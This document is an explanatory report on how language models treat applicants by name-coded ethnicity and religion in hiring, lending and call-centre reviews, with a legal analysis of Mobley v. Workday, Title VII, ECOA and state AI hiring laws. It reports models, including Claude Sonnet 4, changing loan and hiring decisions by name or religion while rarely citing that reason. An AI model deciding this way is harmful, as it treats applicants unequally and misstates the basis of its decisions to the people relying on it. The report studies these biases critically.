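Field experiments give some evidence of how human recruiters treat applicants whose names suggest a Muslim background, but the names usually signal origin rather than religion. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024) cites a worldwide meta-analysis in which Arab applicants received 41 percent fewer positive responses than majority applicants. In recent Belgian experiments, the gap was 21 percent for Arab applicants and 15 percent for Turkish applicants.

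In June 2023, Lippens ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 and found a smaller penalty. The test used 1,920 real vacancies from the public employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Each vacancy had 18 fictitious applicants, a man and a woman from each of nine groups, all with the same CV and Belgian nationality. All the text given to the model was in Dutch, and it rated how likely it would be to invite each applicant to an interview, from 1 to 100.

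The table compares each group with applicants who had Dutch-coded names. The cutoff of 75 is one an employer might choose. The last column gives the worldwide estimates for human recruiters, which are based on different names and comparison groups.

| Name-coded group | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 invitations at a cutoff of 75 | Human recruiters' positive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White American | 0.96 points lower | 7% fewer | – |
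| Arab | 1.41 points lower | 15% fewer | 41% fewer |
| Turkish | 1.75 points lower | 14% fewer | 25% fewer (Western Asian) |
| Asian | 2.16 points lower | 19% fewer | 33% fewer |
| Eastern European | 2.42 points lower | 17% fewer | 28% fewer |

Small differences in score turn into larger differences in invitations because GPT-3.5 gave 42 percent of the applications a score of exactly 70. A cutoff of 75 rejects all of these applications, and only about a fifth of the Dutch-coded applicants pass. At a cutoff of 50, nearly everyone passes.

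GPT-3.5 preferred local names in Dutch applications to Flemish employers. White American names lost about two-thirds as many points as Arab-coded names, which suggests that some of the penalty has little to do with minority status. The two groups differed by 0.46 points. In a simple test that treats them as separate samples, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. Comparing the names within each vacancy would be more sensitive.

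Lippens suggests that the model inferred weaker language skills from the names, although all the CVs for a vacancy listed the same skills. The penalty for non-Dutch names was 1.3 points in jobs that required good Dutch and 1.9 points in jobs that required very good Dutch. The difference fits this explanation, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

Turkish-coded women did worse than Turkish-coded men. The published coefficients put the difference at about 1.2 points. (The article's text gives 1.78, but that figure is how much the gap between women and men differs from the gap among Dutch-coded applicants.)

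Lippens did not repeat prompts to measure how much ratings vary at random. But each group had 3,840 ratings, so random variation largely averages out and can't explain why every other group scored lower than applicants with Dutch-coded names. It could explain much of the variation between individual names, which had only about 43 ratings each. One Central African name scored 7 points higher than another, a gap that some pairs among 812 names will show by chance.

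A later test found much smaller differences for names from similar backgrounds. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 requests, such as an application for a mortgage, a work visa or an adoption, in English and Dutch, and recorded the probability that the model would answer "yes". The table shows the differences, in percentage points, from the average of all six groups in the study when only a name signalled the person's background.

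| Model and language | Moroccan-coded | Turkish-coded | Dutch-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | −0.90 | −0.54 | −1.01 |
| GPT-3.5, Dutch | −1.20 | −0.83 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o, English | +0.50 | −0.31 | +0.23 |
| GPT-4o, Dutch | +0.50 | −0.28 | −1.54 |

In Dutch, GPT-3.5 favoured Dutch-coded over Moroccan-coded names by about 1.1 points, while GPT-4o favoured Moroccan-coded names by about 2.0. GPT-4o ranked Dutch-coded names last in Dutch, so neither model shows the general preference for local names that Lippens found.

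Huijzer and Chen measured how much the probability of "yes" varied from noise alone. In a trial with 200 prompts, it varied by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The differences are therefore real for these names and requests, but they may not hold for others. The study used only four names for each combination of background and sex, all generated by GPT-4o. Many requests also received a near-certain "yes" or "no", which left little room for a name to affect the answer. When the answer was less certain, Moroccan-coded names scored about 3 points below the average with GPT-3.5 and 1 to 3 points above it with GPT-4o.

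### Religion in loan decisions

In a 2021 experiment by Abid, Farooqi and Zou, cited by Lippens, GPT-3 consistently linked Muslims with violence. This gave researchers reason to expect models to disadvantage Muslims, but an association in generated text doesn't show how a model will judge an application. For example, models that linked Chilean surnames with the elite did not reliably score those surnames higher.

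Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether religion affected GPT-3.5's loan decisions, using the invented applications from their study of unstated reasons. They signalled religion by a name or an explicit statement. The table lists the statistically significant differences in approval rate, in percentage points.

| Signal | Favoured group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Buddhist | Hindu | 4.8 |
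| Name | Buddhist | Christian | 4.6 |
| Name | Muslim | Christian | 3.5 |
| Name | Buddhist | Muslim | 3.2 |
| Name | Muslim | Hindu | 3.0 |
| Statement | Muslim | Jewish | 5.7 |
| Statement | Muslim | Buddhist | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5 approved more loans under Muslim-coded names than under Christian-coded ones. Buddhist-coded names did better still, but when religion was stated outright, Muslims did better than Buddhists. This reversal makes it hard to say that the model preferred a religion. Buddhist-coded names also tend to be East or Southeast Asian, and in another comparison the model favoured Asian over European names by 3.3 points. The advantage of Buddhist-coded names over Christian-coded ones may therefore be an effect of ethnicity.

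Each version of an application received only one answer, so the experiment did not measure how much answers vary when the same version is repeated. The significance test checks only whether answers changed more often in one direction than the other, so this random variation is unlikely to explain the direction of these gaps, but it makes their size less certain.

Arcuschin and colleagues also ran 64 comparisons of religion, ethnicity, culture and sex in English, Arabic and Russian. GPT-3.5 showed six significant differences in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian. The one in Arabic favoured Latin American over Indian applicants by 4.0 points. The lack of significant differences in Russian doesn't prove that the model was fairer in that language.

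The one result for a newer model comes from stated religion rather than names. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application gave a minority religion instead of a majority one, with the same financial details. Claude cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the answers where the decision changed. The experiment groups minority religions together, so the 3.7-point difference doesn't show how Claude treats any one of them.

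### Names in call-centre reviews

Discrimination based on religion or ethnicity can also affect people who already have a job. Call centres use language models to check recorded conversations, for example to see whether the employee greeted the customer, and the results can influence pay and promotion. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed the employee's name, for example from John to Sathya to signal Indian ethnicity, or from Daniel to Imran to signal that the employee was Muslim instead of Christian.

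When only the name signalled ethnicity, the flip rate averaged 6.02 percent. When the researchers added other cues, such as a few Spanish words for a Hispanic employee, it rose to 9.71 percent. The added words changed what the employee said on the call, so the increase can't be attributed to ethnicity alone.

Flip rates don't show whether Imran or Daniel received worse reviews, and they include noise. The average "robustness" rate was 3.80 percent. If that is how often an answer changes when the transcript stays the same, changing the ethnicity of the name added only about 2 percentage points. The net difference between the groups could be even smaller, or zero.

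These reviews leave less room for judgement than hiring does, because a transcript usually shows whether someone greeted the customer. But even a rate of 2 percent could matter if a company reviews every call, since an employee with 1,000 reviewed answers a month would have about 20 that depended on the name.

### Placeholder results in MIRAGE

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test of anti-Muslim bias in hiring, lending, content moderation and summaries of refugee claims. The abstract reports that decisions differed by 9 to 22 percentage points between Muslims and others with identical evidence, but these figures are not experimental results. A note above the main results table calls its numbers "illustrative placeholders", the limitations section also calls them placeholders, and several chart captions say that the results await replication. If confirmed, the gaps would be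 among the largest in this field.

The reported increase in violent associations from step-by-step reasoning also differs between the abstract (12 to 34 percent) and the main text (50 to 58 percent). Several entries in the bibliography are marked as placeholders. Someone who read only the abstract would not see these problems, because it presents the figures as findings.

Real data would not fully solve the problem, because the paper's main measure of unequal decisions doesn't separate bias from noise. It averages the absolute difference between two scores. If repeated scores for the same person have a standard deviation of 10 points, two single scores will differ by about 11 points on average even when religion has no influence, which would fall within the range the abstract reports. The paper also defines a signed difference, in which random variation would tend to cancel out, and a future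 test should rely on that.

The planned experiment would still be useful, but the figures are not evidence of anything until someone runs it. It would compare Muslims with Christians, Jews, Hindus and secular people on cases where the evidence could support either decision. Refugee claims would be a particularly valuable addition, since a biased summary can influence an official who never sees the model's own judgement.

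### Separating religion from ethnicity

Replacing Daniel with Imran changes the apparent religion, but it also suggests family origins in South Asia or the Middle East, and perhaps a recent migration. If a model treats the two men differently, the name alone can't show which of these mattered. Many Arabs are Christian and most Muslims are not Arab, so Lippens's result for Arab-coded names is evidence about perceived origin, and only indirectly about religion.

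For some groups, names can at least partly separate origin from religion. An auditor could compare Elias Haddad with Mohammed Haddad, whose shared surname suggests Arab origin while their first names suggest different religions. The auditor would first have to check that the model draws both inferences. Names are much less useful for other groups. A surname such as Cohen suggests both Jewish ancestry and Jewish religion, and Singh is common among both Sikhs and Hindus.

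Another option is to keep the name the same and add a line about volunteering at a mosque, church, temple or synagogue. This isolates religion better, but it tests the effect of a stated affiliation instead of a name. The reversal between Muslims and Buddhists in the loan experiment shows that results may depend on which signal is used. A model might also react to an unusual combination of name and religion, such as the Hindu affiliation given to an applicant named Miguel Garcia in one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples.

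Caste raises a similar problem within a single religion and country. Many Indian surnames suggest a caste to people who know them, but none of these experiments compared surnames from different castes. The deposit test put all Hindi names in one group. Such an audit can measure how a model treats Indian names on average, but it could miss a preference for high-caste surnames if a penalty for low-caste ones offsets it.

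## Mobley v. Workday and United States employment law

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. *Mobley v. Workday* has become the leading US case on whether a company that sells AI screening tools is liable for discrimination. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether the tools discriminate. The surviving claims rest on disparate impact, while a name-swap experiment tests for disparate treatment, so even a win for Mobley would not settle what such an experiment proves in court.

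### The allegations

Employers use Workday's platform on their own websites to collect and screen applications. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out Mobley's allegations, which Judge Rita Lin had to accept as true at that stage. Mobley alleges that the software recommends some applicants and rejects others, and that it was trained on biased data. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so a program could have inferred his race and age without his name. Some employers also required a personality test, which he says screens out people with depression and anxiety.

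The insurer Unum rejected Mobley at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a program made the decision but doesn't show why. The long run of rejections is also weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems. According to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with those odds each time would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. With so many people applying, a few would be rejected that many times in a row even without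 discrimination.

Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers control whom they reject.

### When a software company counts as an agent

The three most relevant federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and two others that cover age (from 40) and disability. All three bind employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agent, meaning a person or company that acts for the employer, not an AI agent. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor.

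Judge Lin ruled on July 12, 2024 that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program then does that job. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire, whereas Workday's tools allegedly do.

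At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects every graduate of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know this to be liable for intentional discrimination. In that case, no one would be liable for it unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because he did not plausibly allege that it finds candidates for employers. She decided only that the complaint's allegations, if true, would make Workday an agent of employers, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. Workday still argues that recruiters make the decisions and that a court could only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent.

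### Which claims remain

In the same order, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing that a policy will hurt a group is not the same as intending that harm. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerges.

| Claim | Theory | Position in early December 2026 |
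|---|---|---|
| Race and age, intentional | Treatment | Dismissed in July 2024 |
| Race, Black applicants | Impact | Continuing |
| Sex | Impact | Continuing |
| Age | Impact | Continuing, with more than 15,000 people joined |
| Disability | Impact | Continuing |
| Race, sex and age under California law | Impact | Continuing since a ruling in June 2026 |
| Race, Asian American applicant | Impact | Dismissed in June 2026 |

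The 15,000 people joined after Lin let the age claim go ahead as a collective action in May 2025. That decision was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* calls its standard low. The age claim also has a legal weakness, because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring age claims based on impact. Workday raised this point again in January 2026, HR Dive reports, but Lin let the impact claims proceed in March, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). Workday can still appeal at the end of the case.

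The ruling of June 22, 2026 widened the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California law can apply even to applicants who live in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed the Asian American plaintiff's race claim without deciding whether it had merit, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

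The plaintiffs asked on September 14 to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and Workday opposed this on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three different features, which two companies built and each customer configures. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

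The comparison between employers does not establish that rejection rates were equal, a finding that would be damaging. People join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would be similar whether or not the software made rejection more likely. Workday's point that most of the 15,000 can't show that the tools scored them is harder to answer. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

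### Could a name swap prove disparate treatment?

Title VII forbids employers from refusing to hire someone because of their race or another protected trait. Suppose an applicant named Lakisha Washington suspects that a language model rejected her because of her name. To rely on a test that swaps the name on her application, she would have to show that the name changed the decision, that it did so because it signaled her race, that the employer or vendor is legally responsible for the difference, and that the difference harmed her.

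To show that her name caused her rejection, an applicant would need the employer's own model, prompt and job description, because each of these can change the gap between names or even reverse it. The employer could then reply that the model gives different answers to the same application even when the name stays the same. If the model accepts her application in 40 of 100 runs under her own name and in 60 of 100 as Emily Larson, the name accounts for 20 of the 60 rejections. Nobody can tell whether her rejection was one of those 20, and a plaintiff in a civil case has to show that her account is more likely true than not. An applicant can therefore be unable to prove that her name caused her rejection even when its effect is clear over many runs.

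Names can suggest social class as well as race, so the employer could argue that the model reacted to class, which Title VII does not protect. Volunteers in Morla and colleagues' study did associate Black-coded names with lower status. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that an employer who bases a decision on years of service does not necessarily base it on age, even though the two usually go together. Lakisha's best answer is to test many names in each group, including some that suggest the same class, and then to test a different cue for race, such as attendance at a historically Black college. Judge Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have perceived Mobley's race from his degree, but she was ruling on his complaint, not on evidence. If the model did react to class, Lakisha would have to argue disparate impact instead.

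The claim is most likely to fail on responsibility, because the employer may not know that names affect the result and nobody wrote a rule against Lakisha. She could answer that discrimination doesn't require ill will. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead to protect unborn children, and the Supreme Court still found intentional discrimination. But the managers in that case knew they were treating men and women differently.

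An applicant's claim of intentional discrimination would be stronger if the employer kept using a screening tool after seeing an audit that showed it gave different answers to identical applications under different names. The employer might cite the rule that awareness isn't intent, which defeated Mobley's intentional discrimination claim. But that rule comes from disputes about neutral policies with unequal effects, and such a tool is hard to call neutral. This argument has not been tested in *Mobley*.

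Invented applicants suffer no harm, so they can't sue. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed Title VII suits by people who had applied for a job only to test the employer, but they were real people whom the employer had dealt with. A real applicant named Lakisha would have to show that the tool was switched on, that it scored her, and that the score affected the outcome. She might not have to show that she would otherwise have got the job. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the injury in the age claim against Workday is being denied the chance to compete on equal terms.

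Synthetic applicants are most useful as evidence of how a tool behaves, alongside records of how it handled a real application. A vendor's own tests may be unavailable. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. This makes outside tests more valuable, if the testers can get access to the tool.

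### But-for cause and motivating factor

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the ordinary test of causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. If it does, that thing is a but-for cause. A name swap follows nearly the same procedure. A decision can have several but-for causes, so an employer can't avoid liability by citing a weak reference if the applicant would have passed with the same reference and a different race.

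Title VII also allows a claim when race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if there were other reasons for it. Suppose a model scores an application 73 under a Black-coded name and 77 under a white-coded one. With a cutoff of 75, race is a but-for cause of the rejection, assuming that the name stands for race. With a cutoff of 80, the applicant fails either way. She can still argue that race was a motivating factor, but if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, the court can't award damages or order it to hire her. The court can still order the employer to stop discriminating and pay her legal fees. Age claims, and race claims under an older statute, Section 1981, require but-for cause.

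Title VII protects individuals, so a zero average gap between groups is not a defence. In *Bostock*, the Court noted that an employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine doubles its exposure to liability instead of cancelling it. GPT-oss-120b had almost no race gap in Gao and colleagues' test, but it still treated the two versions differently in 2,803 pairs. Each rejected version could in principle support a claim, but only if race caused the difference, rather than noise or a quirk of one name.

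### Gaps that favour minority-coded names

Most of the newer models with a detectable race gap favour Black-coded names, so an applicant with a complaint may well be white. Until 2025, some federal courts made such an applicant's case harder to bring. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services. It gave a lesbian woman a promotion Ames wanted, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. Because Ames belonged to a majority group, the appeals court required her to show additional "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority.

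In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a higher standard of proof for majority-group plaintiffs, because Title VII protects every individual regardless of group. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the department had discriminated against Ames.

In an example from Karvonen and Marks, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a résumé under the name Todd Baker but accepted the same résumé under the name Tamika Williams. The example shows how such a case might proceed. In many discrimination cases, the employer gives a lawful reason for its decision and the plaintiff tries to show that the reason is a pretext. A matched pair is good evidence of pretext, since the stated reason applied equally to both versions of the résumé. A real Todd Baker would still face the same objections as Lakisha, including the one about intent.

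Even a large relative advantage for one group may leave most rejected applicants from the other unable to prove that bias caused their rejection. When Karvonen and Marks told GPT-4o to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it accepted Black-coded candidates twice as often as white-coded ones. It rejected about 94 of every 100 white-coded candidates, and would have rejected roughly 6 fewer at the Black-coded rate, so the disparity accounts for about one in 15 of those rejections. A court order against the practice would therefore be easier to justify than damages for any particular person.

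### Limits on correcting a gap by race

An employer that discovers such a gap can't legally correct it by adding two points to every white-coded application. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court might not regard a language model's score as a test, but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply.

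Throwing out test results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, which the city could have justified only with a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court left employers free to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test.

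The safest corrections are therefore made before any real person applies, and treat every application alike. Deleting all names and choosing a model with a smaller gap both meet these conditions. Karvonen and Marks's edit to a model's activations is less clearly safe. It applies one formula to every résumé, but the formula uses a direction that represents race, and in Mistral it closed the gap by lowering the interview rate of Black-coded candidates. A Black applicant who lost an interview that way might call the edit a racial adjustment, and the employer would reply that it removed a racial adjustment.

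### What an employer has to justify

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of discriminatory intent. Under Title VII, the plaintiff has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve the same need with less disparity. In age cases the employer's burden is lighter, because it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

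The court in *Mobley* has not considered whether the screening was justified. In 2024 Judge Lin found the first part of the claim plausible because Mobley had been rejected by many employers in different industries that all used Workday's screening. At trial, the plaintiffs would need evidence about real groups of applicants, which a name swap can't provide.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule doesn't bind courts, and passing it doesn't shield an employer from liability. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not if it involves only a few people.

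Auditors often combine the ratio with a significance test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5 percent level. If an employer selects 180 of 300 white applicants and 22 of 50 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.1, so the difference is significant. If it instead selects 11 of 25 Black applicants, the ratio is still 0.73, but z falls to 1.6, which is not significant.

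### How a pooled audit can hide individual jobs

A vendor's tools can pass the four-fifths test overall but fail it for many of the jobs they screen. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern at pymetrics, which also appears in Mobley's complaint as part of Workday's screening. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. A model trained on the play of at least 50 current employees in the role scores the applicants, and some jobs share a model. These are not language models and they do not use résumés, so swapping applicants' names would not reveal any bias in them.

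The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all jobs, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, which every other racial group also met.

The researchers tested each job separately, in line with the federal guidelines. They flagged a job only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of jobs tested. The tool put Black applicants at a disadvantage in 10.6 percent of the jobs, or about 82 of the 772 with enough data. Those jobs received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants. The tool put Asian applicants at a disadvantage in 5.3 percent of jobs.

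An invented example with two jobs shows how pooling hides this.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.91 |

A Black applicant for one job does not benefit from a higher selection rate in another. Grouping the pymetrics jobs by occupation obscured the disparities in individual jobs almost as much as pooling them all. Only architecture and engineering had selection-rate ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants.

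If Black applicants to the flagged jobs had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that any employer broke the law, since they could not tell whether the games predict performance or whether a less discriminatory model existed. US law may not cover some of the jobs. Only 16 percent of applicants reported living in the United States, over half gave no country, and the most common city was London. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, and those who did may not be typical.

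The same data are relevant to Mobley's hundred rejections. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4 percent were recommended for none, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In Kline and colleagues' experiment on 108 employers, by contrast, rejection from every job was about as common as expected by chance. Many rejections through one vendor can therefore reflect a single judgement. This makes a common cause in Mobley's case more plausible, but it doesn't show that the cause is race, age or disability.

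### Federal enforcement

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give them low priority. The EEOC had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss in 2024, citing its guidance on AI and adverse impact. Bloomberg Government notes that this guidance later disappeared. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on an internal memo instructing EEOC staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

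None of this changes Title VII, because only Congress can repeal the disparate-impact provisions it added in 1991. Applicants can still sue once the EEOC closes their complaint, as Mobley did with his own lawyers, but they lose the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records before a lawsuit. Disparate treatment remains a federal priority, and the EEOC has encouraged complaints about diversity programmes that disadvantage white or male workers. A model that favours names associated with minority groups may now attract more federal attention than a tool that looks neutral but screens out Black applicants.

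### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known audit requirement. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision on hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit reports selection ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no pass mark. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers, so an audit that follows it could hide disparities, as merging data did at pymetrics.

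Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

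Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not anyone intended that effect. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and they must tell applicants and employees that they use AI for these decisions. The law does not require an audit.

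California's employment regulations on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. They define an agent to include a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf, which is close to Lin's reading of federal law. Employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which gives applicants a better chance of finding out whether a tool scored them. Courts can also consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. Separate privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice of automated hiring decisions from January 1, 2027.

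According to Mills, a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious of these laws. It would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in hiring and other important decisions. The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026, then appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on notices, explanations and human review, due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

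## The law on credit, housing and services, and European rules

Samir Khalil, a hypothetical applicant born in Ohio to a family from Lebanon, applies for a mortgage. His brother has sent him $6,000 towards the down payment. The lender's language model flags the transfer as possibly foreign, so the loan officer asks for proof of where the money came from. By the time his brother finds the papers, Samir's interest rate offer has expired, even though the lender hasn't refused him anything and nobody there dislikes Arabs.

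Toles and colleagues measured only the flags, so the delay and the lost rate are suppositions. But a flag like this might well recur if Samir applied again. On their main set of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the second version of a question wrong 76 percent of the time when it had got the first version wrong, and 7 percent of the time when it had got the first version right. Most errors therefore came from fixed mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that all wire transfers are international, and not from chance.

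### When a delay counts as credit discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. It doesn't list ethnicity, which usually falls under race or national origin. In an employment case, *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court defined national origin as the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. Under that definition, Samir is protected even though he was born in Ohio.

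The Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including the handling of an application. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The regulation's official commentary gives an example close to Samir's case, in which a lender asks a minority applicant for more documents than it asks of a similar applicant from the majority. The commentary also protects applicants from discrimination based on the people they deal with, so it doesn't matter that the flagged name was the brother's.

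The question of intent is harder. Under the commentary, disparate treatment is illegal even without a conscious intent to discriminate, which helps Samir. But the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April 2026, adds a comment under which criteria that look neutral are unlawful only if they are proxies for a protected trait "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting a group. The lender would argue that "possibly foreign money" is a neutral criterion and that it never meant to single out Arabs. Samir would reply that a criterion isn't neutral if the same deposit passes when the sender is called Larson. The comment took effect only in July 2026, so courts have had little time to decide which argument fits a language model.

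Another comment in the same rule assumes that credit scoring systems generally treat all applicants objectively. That is plausible for a scorecard with a fixed list of variables that excludes the applicant's name. A language model reads the whole file, including names, so the assumption doesn't apply to it.

Lenders can use matched pairs to test themselves. ECOA lets them withhold the results of a voluntary self-test from government agencies and applicants if the test creates new data and the lender corrects any likely violation. Invented applications appear to qualify, but a review of existing loan files would not. Name swaps are also practical because lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants for their race, so they have to guess it when they compare real applicants.

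### The end of the effects test

Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The April rule removed the test and added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for it. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The CFPB relies on the wording of ECOA. When the Supreme Court accepted impact claims under other statutes, it looked for language about the consequences of an action, but ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. The effects test came instead from the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB also worried that lenders might consider race when designing their policies, to avoid unequal results.

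Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts had accepted impact claims for about 50 years, while Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. The history favours the NCLC, but the Act's wording gives the CFPB a serious argument, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows impact claims. Its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so the new rule won't settle the question either.

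Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing groups and two firms that analyse lending models for bias filed the first in Washington in May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on October 29.

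The change to Regulation B matters less for name swaps than for other kinds of evidence, because a name swap tests for disparate treatment, which remains illegal. If an agent ignored names but flagged every transfer made through a hawala broker, it might delay far more applicants from some ethnic groups than from others, and swapping names wouldn't reveal the disparity. Under the old regulation, the lender might have had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful rule would have met it as well. Under the new one, an applicant who can't show intent has no ECOA claim unless a court rejects the CFPB's interpretation.

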